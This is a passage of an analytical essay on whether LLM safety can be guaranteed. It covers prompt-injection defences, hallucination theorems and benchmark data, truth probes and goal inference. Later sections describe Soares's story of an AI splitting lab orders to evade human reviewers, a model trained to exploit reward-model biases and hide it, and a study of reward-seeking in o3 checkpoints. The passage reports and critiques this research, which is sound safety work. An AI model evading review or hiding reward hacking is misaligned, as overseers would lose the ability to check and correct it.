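The argument from data and command may hold for the network but not for the system around it. In CaMeL, the quarantined model can have every weakness that Willison and Schneier describe, but even a planted command that takes it over completely can't add an action to the plan. CaMeL's guarantee about actions therefore doesn't require a proof about the model's weights. ASIDE, by contrast, marks data inside the network, and the response to that marking depends on the trained weights.

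A defender of the argument can reply that this is a different guarantee from the one people wanted. CaMeL protects the plan by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes it, so it can't offer the same protection when the text is supposed to shape the plan. Suppose the recruiter wants an assistant to handle whatever applicants ask for by email. The recruiter could limit the assistant to moving an interview, sending a form or withdrawing an application, and only for the applicant who wrote. No email could then make the assistant do anything else, but the recruiter would have to answer any other request personally or trust the model's judgment.

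## Truth and fluency: the argument that models must make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

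According to the argument from truth and fluency, nobody can guarantee that a model will be truthful, because pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true, and nothing in the architecture marks what is true. Many writers go further and say that every model, however good, must sometimes make things up.

An email program can help distinguish data from commands by recording who wrote each piece of text, but no program can label every sentence on the web as true or false. If a birthday is missing from everything a model has received, the model can get it right only by luck, whatever its weights. But it can still avoid a false answer by saying that it doesn't know. To do that, it must separate the questions it can answer from those it can't, which doesn't require having all the answers.

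### The octopus and the bullshitter

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the argument a philosophical form in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it becomes good at predicting the messages. It then cuts the cable and poses as one of the islanders. It can send back a suitable compliment when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, but it can't give useful advice when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning, the link between words and what speakers use them to communicate.

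Part of this is the erasure argument. Suppose that people on another pair of islands said "coconut" when they meant mangoes, and otherwise sent the same messages. The octopus would receive the same signals in both cases, so nothing it computed could depend on the fruit. But its replies would suit both pairs of islanders, and being unable to tell two cases apart makes a behavior impossible only if the cases need different replies. The islander facing the bear does need a particular reply, but the octopus fails there because the messages never covered bears or weapons. Someone who had read about bears but never seen one could do better.

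Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that text can convey those relations. Bender and Koller's premise also fits current models less well than those of 2020, because many models now take in images and the later stages of training reward correct answers as well as likely words.

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater published "ChatGPT is bullshit". They borrowed the term from Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar cares about the truth and tries to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, meaning text produced without concern for truth. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model misperceives something, when in their view the same process produces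 its true and false sentences.

They may be right about concern, but reliability doesn't depend on it. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions in the database, does well-formed sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It has no concern for truth, but it never gives a false answer if its database is correct. Concern doesn't guarantee reliability either, since sincere people often make mistakes.

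### A truth built to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, tried to prove the strong claim for every language model that a computer could run. They imagine a world with exactly one correct answer to each question, and count any other answer as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalization, the method by which the mathematician Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models and all the questions, then chooses the correct answers so that each model gets at least one wrong. With three models, and answers that are numbers:

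| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Each correct answer is one more than the number in bold above it. Model 0 is therefore wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and model 2 about question 2. The list can go on forever and include every model at every stage of its training.

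In a second theorem, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers given by the model with the same number and by every earlier model in the list. The correct answer to question 2 could then be anything except 1, 9 or 3. Model 0 is wrong about every question, and model 1 is wrong about every question from question 1 onwards. The same pattern holds for the later models, so each model makes infinitely many mistakes.

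The proof is valid, but it constructs the truth from the models' answers. It shows that every model would be wrong under some possible truth, not that every model must be wrong about actual birthdays or chemistry. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real world, but that doesn't make their specially built function the answer to anything people ask. The construction also doesn't depend on whether a network marks which statements are true, and it would work just as well against a printed encyclopedia.

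Under the formal definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is the one correct answer. Yet Xu and colleagues write that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate. They add that the theorem for all computable models doesn't apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, such as a database or a search engine.

Other writers treat the theorem as a practical limit. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls hallucination "an innate limitation rooted in the very nature of computability" and concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage it rather than eliminate it. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the diagonal proof.

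Xu and colleagues also name some tasks that real models fail at. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40 there are about a trillion such strings, so a model with limited time can't finish. But a model could leave the list unfinished or decline the task without making up a fact.

### What abstaining costs

Computers can't solve some problems that weren't specially constructed to be unsolvable, such as deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. A system that has to answer yes or no in every case will therefore get at least one wrong. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, takes this as known and asks what changes if the system may abstain. A hallucination here is a wrong yes or no, and abstaining never counts as one. A system can then avoid all hallucinations by always abstaining, so the interesting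 question is how much it can answer without hallucinating.

Imamura uses the example of arithmetic, where, given a fixed set of axioms, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No program that always finishes can output yes for every provable statement and no for every disprovable one. A program that always finishes and never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that do have a proof or disproof. A program that searched through all possible proofs would eventually settle every such statement, but it would run forever on the statements that have neither.

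This limit holds for any program, and Imamura points out that the system's internal design is irrelevant, so a built-in label for truth wouldn't remove it. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors about ordinary facts. It doesn't even apply to all of mathematics. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can settle every statement, though it may take impractically long.

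### Infinitely many errors, almost never

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof but deny that it explains any practical failure. They define a hallucination as an answer outside a set of acceptable answers, which can include admitting ignorance or saying that a question has no answer. They then ask how probable errors are rather than how many exist.

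Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from question 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but the probability that a user asks one of those questions is only 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of a hallucination can be brought as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough correct training data drawn from the same distribution as users' questions. Their proof uses a program that memorizes the training examples and returns a blank for anything else. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters. The researchers don't recommend building this program. Their proof shows that infinitely many errors need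 not mean frequent errors, but it gives no reason to expect a low error rate from a real model.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) challenges the assumption that training data and users' questions come from the same distribution. In an open world, the future may not resemble the past, and people will bring tasks that nobody foresaw. Xu separates false memorization, where a model contradicts a fact in its training data, from false generalization, where it wrongly extends a pattern to a new case. Developers can in principle correct false memorization, but Xu considers false generalization inevitable, because no finite experience can guarantee what the next case will be. Bertrand Russell's example was a turkey that expected to be fed at the usual hour every day, including the day it was slaughtered.

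Xu allows a system to answer "I don't know" and agrees that this would prevent many errors that others call inevitable. But a system that gave this answer to every question outside its records would be no better than a database. For example, a system given 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. Adding a second model to detect errors would not solve the problem, because the detector also has to generalize.

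This is the philosophical problem of induction, and it applies to people as much as to networks. It is a good argument against a guarantee, but "inevitable" is too strong. The counting networks of Lee and colleagues generalized correctly to every input in their range. An open world makes errors very likely, but how often a model makes them, and how often it states them with confidence, depends on the model and its use.

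### Facts that appear only once

The best-known statistical result quantifies the error rate of one kind of model. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. No rule lets a model work out such a fact if the training data doesn't contain it. Kalai and Vempala count any false statement about such facts as a hallucination. In their setting, the model writes without a prompt and has no option to say "I don't know".

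A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model's probabilities for statements match, on average, how often those statements appear in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model that is systematically too confident or too cautious can reduce its prediction error by adjusting its probabilities.

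Suppose the training data contains 100 million correct statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once.

1. Alan Turing devised an estimate for such cases: the share of observations that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. So about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people missing from the data.
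2. A calibrated model imitates this pattern, so about 20% of its own birthday statements are about such people.
3. It has no information about their birthdays, so each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.
4. About 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of its birthday statements are therefore false.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, their bound for this example is:

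> error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

N is the number of training statements, here 100 million, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The bound needs a lot of data because with only 10,000 statements, the third term alone would be about 0.9, and the bound would rule out nothing.

A calibrated model still makes errors when it is allowed to say "I don't know", because it has to use the phrase about as often as its training text does. If people in the text usually give a date, the model usually will too. A model could avoid the errors by declining to answer whenever it is asked about an unfamiliar person, but then δ would be large.

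Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination is not inevitable. Later training can reduce it, though the model becomes less calibrated. They also find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent facts that appear repeatedly in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books. Models do invent book titles, so that error must have another cause, perhaps that networks store titles less reliably than a database would. The bound doesn't depend on the architecture. It comes from the training objective and the data, not from the lack of a mark for truth.

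### Writing and judging

Kalai and colleagues (2025) generalize this result by comparing the task of writing a statement with that of judging whether one is valid. They count plausible falsehoods as hallucinations and "I don't know" as a valid response.

Suppose a subject has 1,000 plausible false statements and far fewer true ones. A test draws half its items from real text, which is all true, and half from the 1,000 falsehoods, each equally likely. A language model can be used to judge the items by accepting any statement it would write with a probability above 1 in 1,000. This judge can make two kinds of error, accepting a false statement or rejecting a true one.

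- It accepts a false statement. That statement makes up 1/2,000 of the test but more than 1/1,000 of what the model writes.
- It rejects true statements. If these make up 10% of real text, they make up 5% of the test. A calibrated model then writes statements with low probabilities about 10% of the time, and nearly all of those are false, because there are so few true ones.

Either way, the model's error rate when writing is about twice its error rate when judging, or more:

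> writing errors ≥ 2 × judging errors − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ

Anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart therefore causes errors in writing too. Models rarely misspell words because spelling has clear patterns, but they are more likely to get birthdays wrong because birthdays have no pattern to learn.

The researchers limit their conclusion to base models, which have been pretrained but have not gone through the later stages of training. Their program with a database and a calculator is a counterexample to any broader claim, though it proves only that a narrow system can avoid errors, not that a broadly useful one can. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%,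 because some questions cannot be answered.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues blame tests for much of the guessing that remains after later training. On most benchmarks, a correct answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If benchmarks deducted 3 points for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 2.6 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% confident.

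In a later version of this work, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions. They also tried a simple check. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The paper's scores imply these rates:

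| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult, so these are not error rates for everyday use. They do show how much the number of wrong answers depends on how often a model declines to answer. Opus 4.5 gave fewer correct answers than GPT-5 and also fewer wrong ones, because it declined far more often. The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, with no change to its weights. It also reduced the number of correct answers, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank GPT-5 lower with the check than without it.

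Incentives at test time are only part of the explanation. The researchers also told the models that declining a question would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer. Without the check, all four models still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by declining every question. Even with the check, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong 9% of the time, because a model can give the same false answer twice.

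### Does every extra word add risk?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a different argument in talks from 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

> (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 500, this is about 0.7%. LeCun concluded that models writing one token at a time are bound to fail on long answers, and that better training can't fix this.

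The formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that 5% of answers have errors in 20% of their tokens, and the other 95% have none. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but 95% of the answers are correct.

It also assumes that no error is ever corrected. A model can't delete a token, but it can write that an earlier step was wrong and try again. If each new token introduces an error with probability 1%, and removes an existing one with probability 10%, the chance that no error remains settles at

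> 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

however long the text becomes.

Kalai and Vempala raise a more basic objection to blaming errors on generating text one token at a time. Any probability distribution over whole documents can also be expressed as a series of next-token probabilities, so generating text this way isn't in itself a statistical source of error, though it may make some computations harder.

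Models' success on long tasks is now strong evidence against the formula with any fixed e near 1%. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's mathematical results in October 2026 took at least a million tokens. With e = 0.01, the chance of producing a million tokens without an error is about 1 in 10^4,365. Even a 50% chance would require an error rate below one per million tokens. OpenAI didn't release its success rate, but no feasible number of attempts would make success likely at e = 0.01, so the models must have recovered from many of their errors.

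A weaker version of LeCun's claim fits the evidence better. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord examined test results from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He found that the results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Longer tasks carry more risk, but the architecture does not fix the risk per minute. METR had found that the length of task the best agents completed half the time was doubling about every seven months.

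### Looking for truth inside the network

The theorems leave open whether models learn to distinguish true statements from false ones during training. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models simple statements, such as "The city of Beijing is in China," and recorded the networks' activations. The activations for true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Probes trained to tell true from false on one subject, such as comparisons of numbers, often worked on another, such as the locations of cities. When Marks and Tegmark shifted a model's activations along the direction from false to true, the model treated a false statement as true.

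They checked that this direction did more than track likely text. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is a more likely word there than "Japan". In a set of such negated statements, the false ones tended to be more likely than the true ones, so a probe that measured only how likely the text was would have done badly.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann were skeptical of such probes. In 2023 they tested two earlier kinds and found that the probes often failed on statements only slightly different from those in training, such as the same statements with "not" added. They also pointed out that a probe may detect a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed, rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark got better results by training on statements together with their negations. But their statements were simple and uncontroversial,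 so their experiments couldn't distinguish truth from common belief.

Levinstein and Herrmann also rejected the opposite argument, that representing what is true doesn't help a system predict text. People often write about the world as it is, so a network that represents what is true may predict their words better. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network does this.

### Familiar names

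To decline a question about an unknown birthday, a model only needs to distinguish people it has information about from people it doesn't. Anthropic researchers found a mechanism for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in March 2025. One group of features (patterns of activation that respond to a particular concept) makes the model more likely to say it can't help, and this group is active by default when a user asks a question. Other features respond to familiar people and things, and suppress the default.

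When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "known entity" features suppressed the refusal and the model answered basketball. For Michael Batkin, a made-up name, the refusal stayed on. When they then activated the "known answer" features, the model said Batkin played chess.

The mechanism can also fail without interference. The model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave a famous paper he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. Familiarity with a person is only a rough guide to whether the network holds the fact it is asked for.

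*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2. Strengthening or weakening them could make the chat model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The features were already present in the base model, so pretraining had apparently produced the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar entities before anyone trained the model to refuse. A later post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a case where the model was familiar with a subject but wrong about it. Asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower, the model confidently placed it in Dubai, and the recognition mechanism worked just as well on this false belief.

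A model that has the distinction may not act on it. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* finds that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether the model will decline. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They compared the scores of the most likely first token of an ordinary answer and the most likely first token of a refusal, such as the start of "I don't know". The difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

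When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, this difference was higher for the answerable one 81% of the time on average. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. Typically, about 5% of the components had the most influence on the decision. Those that favored declining tended to act in later layers than those that favored answering, and were often too weak to reverse the result.

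Nguyen and colleagues are partly right to conclude that hallucination is a failure of control, not of knowledge. A small classifier that read the same components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model at deciding whether to answer, so the network held information that its output didn't use. But a signal that ranks only 81% of pairs correctly will put some questions on the wrong side of any threshold. Amplifying the signal didn't help either. When the researchers multiplied the output of the components that favored declining by as much as 1,000, the models answered almost as many unanswerable questions as before.

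### Support instead of truth

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) presents another impossibility theorem, along with a more useful result. The theorem treats a network's components as bidders competing to shape an answer. One might want the components to report their information truthfully, the answer to be no more confident than the components justify, every relevant component to contribute, and the answer to be the best available. When the components compete over a fact they share, no way of combining them achieves all four.

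Here a hallucination is an answer with more confidence than the components support, so even a correct answer can count as one. A model may answer "I don't know", but that fails to use any relevant information it has. For example, a model asked about the outcome of trade talks might have information that the talks took place but not how they ended. Karpowicz stresses that the theorem is conditional and doesn't prove that any particular answer is false, so it only weakly supports the claim that models must make things up.

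No signal inside a model can certify, in the worst case, that an answer is true, because the facts lie outside the model. But if someone supplies outside evidence, a separate program can sometimes check whether an answer goes beyond what that evidence implies. Karpowicz's more useful result establishes conditions under which a computer can always complete this check.

A check like this can enforce a distinction that the network only partly learns. The recruiter's software could require the model to quote a line of the CV for every qualification it reports, and reject any quotation that doesn't appear there word for word. No made-up quotation would then reach the recruiter, whatever the model's weights. But if the candidate invented the degree, the quotation would pass the check and still mislead the recruiter.

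## Belief and goal: the argument that a model's aims cannot be fixed or checked

A recruiter's model could read every CV accurately and still draw up a bad shortlist because it was picking the candidates who would accept the lowest pay. Its beliefs about the candidates would be right, but it would have the wrong goal. Philosophers explain the difference by direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so it should change when the two disagree. When the world doesn't match a goal, the world should change, and someone who has the goal tries to change it.

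In her 1957 book *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. The two lists may be identical on paper, since they differ only in how each man uses his.

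Older chess programs keep the two things apart. One part of the code records where the pieces are and another scores positions, so a programmer who puts a minus sign in front of the score gets a program that tries to lose. A language model has no such scoring routine, only its weights, and the argument from belief and goal starts there:

1. A network's substrate doesn't mark any weight or activation as a belief or a goal.
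2. To fix a model's aims, someone has to set them and hold them constant while its beliefs change. To check them, someone has to read them.
3. Nobody can set, hold constant or read what a system doesn't store separately.
4. Therefore nobody can fix or check a model's aims.

Step 3 is the linking premise. Its oldest support comes from philosophy.

### Why Alice went to the office

Everyday psychology treats beliefs and desires as things people can gain or lose one at a time. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) gives the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Everyday psychology also assumes that a particular desire either did or didn't cause a particular act. Alice has two reasons to go to the office, to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, but perhaps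 only the second made her go. Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for this picture, in which beliefs and desires are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause behavior.

They then described a small network that had learned to judge 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false, and another that had learned the same sentences plus one more. Each network stored all its sentences together in one set of weights, and the two sets differed throughout. No part of either network was the belief that dogs have fur, and it made little sense to ask which belief had produced an answer. If human memory works like this, they concluded, people don't have beliefs in the everyday sense. They thought the argument extended to desires.

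That conclusion is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues did not try to show that the condition holds. They even expected Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose own complaint about networks concerned systematic thought, to welcome the argument as another reason to reject networks as models of the mind. For AI, whether the condition holds is an experimental question, which researchers have to answer by looking for discrete states in trained networks.

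In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues tested a question close to the one about Alice on a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner, and the network had learned to head for that corner as well as for the cheese. The researchers found 11 channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) that tracked the cheese. Changing a single number in one of them could send the mouse to a square with no cheese on it. When the researchers measured how the presence of the cheese changed the network's activations and subtracted that difference, the mouse largely ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

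So the researchers could turn off one of the network's two aims and leave the other running, although no engineer had built a separate part for either one. Step 3 is therefore too strong as a general rule. But the researchers' control was partial. The network held the cheese's location in several channels, and they had difficulty sending the mouse to squares far from its usual routes.

It is also unclear whether the researchers changed a goal or a belief. A mouse will walk past the cheese whether it has stopped wanting it or no longer knows where it is. The channels encode a location in the maze, and like the word "butter" on Anscombe's lists, that location could be a record of where something is or an instruction about where to go.

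### One table, two opposite goals

Behavior alone can't settle that question. What people do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that more than one combination of the two always fits the behavior an observer sees. They were asking whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any agent.

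They describe an agent's behavior as a policy π, which gives an action for every situation. A reward function R scores each action in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. An explanation of the agent is any pair for which p(R) = π. Suppose that an assistant shortlists qualified candidates and rejects the rest:

| Candidate | What the assistant does | R for shortlisting | R for rejecting | −R for shortlisting | −R for rejecting |
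|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | Shortlists | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Unqualified | Rejects | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A planner that always takes the action with the highest R produces this behavior. So does an anti-planner that has the opposite goal, −R, and always takes the action that scores lowest under −R. The assistant may want good shortlists and be competent, or it may hate good shortlists and always do what it hates most. It may also have no goal at all, in which case R is zero everywhere and the planner is just a list of what to do in each case.

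For any policy, there is a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward function, so every goal is compatible with every pattern of behavior.

The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as most people would suggest, doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two changes of sign, so the opposite goal is never much more complex than the original. The bare list is among the simplest explanations. They also argue, though they don't prove, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these. It would have to include, for instance, exactly how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People can judge one another's motives because they share "normative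 assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as acting sensibly, and observation can't supply those assumptions.

The theorem is correct, but it supports the argument about AI less than one might expect. It assumes an observer who already knows the whole policy. Such an observer would know whether the assistant ever rejects a qualified candidate, and could guarantee its behavior without deciding what its goals are. The choice between R and −R matters when a person or machine will act on the answer. For example, a machine that watches people and then tries to give them what they want will work against them if it picks −R.

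Nobody knows a real model's whole policy, so people ask about its goal to predict what it will do in cases they haven't tested. R with the planner and −R with the anti-planner give the same prediction for every new candidate. The bare list gives no prediction, because it has no entries for unobserved cases. The practical question is therefore whether the model is following some general aim, and which one, and evidence other than behavior can help answer it.

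An engineer could inspect three programs that all fit the table. One picks the option with the highest stored number, another picks the one with the lowest, and the third reads its choice from a list. Changing a stored number could change the choice in the first two programs, but the third has no scores to change. Whether the engineer calls the numbers rewards or costs is a matter of labels, since much ordinary software minimizes a cost. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof does not cover an observer with this kind of access.

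The training history is also evidence, because developers know what they rewarded, but it isn't conclusive. Training rewarded the maze network for reaching the cheese, and the network also learned to head for the corner.

Examining a network's internals doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation either. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results in AI, where probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and have no aims. An explanation of a model's goal therefore needs to be tested against specific alternative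 explanations, and ideally on a network known not to have that goal.

### Goals written as predictions

Active inference, a theory of mind and behavior developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, merges beliefs and goals more completely than a neural network does. An agent in this theory has only probabilities. Its preferences are prior beliefs about what it will experience, and it acts to make those beliefs come true.

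Take an agent in a cold room that "expects" to be warm with probability 0.9. It also predicts that it will be warm with probability 0.95 if it switches on the heater and 0.1 if it doesn't. In a simplified version of the theory, the agent chooses the action whose predicted outcomes are closest to the preferred ones. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

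> heater on: 0.95 ln(0.95/0.9) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.02
>
> heater off: 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76

It switches on the heater. The full theory adds a term that rewards actions for the information they bring.

Researchers disagree about whether this removes the distinction between belief and goal. Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press objected in 2020 that a theory built only on predictions has trouble explaining how wanting something differs from expecting it. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argued in 2022 that active-inference models of decisions contain desires under another name.

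The heater example supports Smith and colleagues. If the heater breaks, the agent should lower its 0.95 after a few cold evenings, but the 0.9 stays the same, so the agent keeps looking for another source of heat. Both numbers are probabilities, but they have opposite directions of fit because the agent's calculations use them differently. A system can therefore pursue goals without having a special kind of state for them. This is only a partial answer to step 3, though, because the designer of such an agent writes its preferences in a separate list that anyone can read or edit, and nobody has written such a list for a language model.

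### A deception with no deceptive part

Developers who can't read a model's goals might still try to train out the worst consequence, the model deceiving them. In his 2023 essay "Deep Deceptiveness", Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that this training could fail even if it seemed to work.

Soares imagines an AI that designs experiments for a biology lab run by people. Training has taught it to drop any thought that resembles deceiving its operators. It notices that long orders are delayed because people review them, but it can't think about the reviewers, since doing so leads towards deception. So it does what it usually does when stuck on a problem, which is to translate the problem into an abstract graph and search for a solution there. The solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small orders before the long one. The long order then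 gets past the reviewers without the AI ever having a thought that its training would have blocked.

In Soares's view, an AI may become deceptive by discovering a fact about the world, which is that deceiving its operators would serve its goal. Developers therefore can't find and remove deceptiveness as if it were a component, and a system that is good at finding useful facts may discover this one by a route that nobody trained against. Blocking the habits that lead to the discovery would make the AI useless, because it needs the same habits to solve ordinary problems.

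Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble. The story assumes an AI with a goal that deception serves, and he offers two solutions. One is to build an AI whose goals deception doesn't serve, and the other is to understand the AI's thinking well enough to notice when harmless habits are combining into a harmful one. The story is a good argument against relying on penalties for recognizable deception, but a poor one for step 3, because the planner of an AI that kept its goal in a separate file, like the old chess programs, could find the same trick. The lab could also defend itself without knowing anything about the AI's thoughts. If ordinary software held every order until a reviewer had signed it, the AI could not avoid review by choosing the right weekday, although a tired reviewer might still sign a bad order.

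Some evidence suggests that training can suppress a model's knowledge without removing it, though this evidence does not concern goals. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the information but leave it in the network.

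### Four teams look for an objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people can find a model's hidden goal. They trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases and to hide this. The model also began to exploit biases that were described in the documents but left out of the further training, which suggests that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models and had not just learned to exploit particular biases.

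Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective by searching the data, trying unusual prompts and using tools to read the network's activations. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a copy of the experiment for others to practice on, and report that methods from the exercise have since informed audits of real models.

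This is a direct counterexample to the claim that nobody can check a network's aims. But it was an easy case in one respect, because researchers had planted the objective and the training data described the biases in plain words. A goal that arose unplanned during reinforcement learning might not be described in any such document. The fourth team could have reported no findings on a model that had a hidden objective, so a clean audit doesn't prove that a model has none.

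### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, ran an experiment with OpenAI on a goal of this unplanned kind. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of its weights saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. They wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what its developers intended or what its grader, the program that scores its answers, would reward. In training, the grader usually rewards what the developers intend, so the two aims produce the same behavior.

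Stating the two sides' preferences in a prompt didn't work well. Some models treated the prompt as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers.

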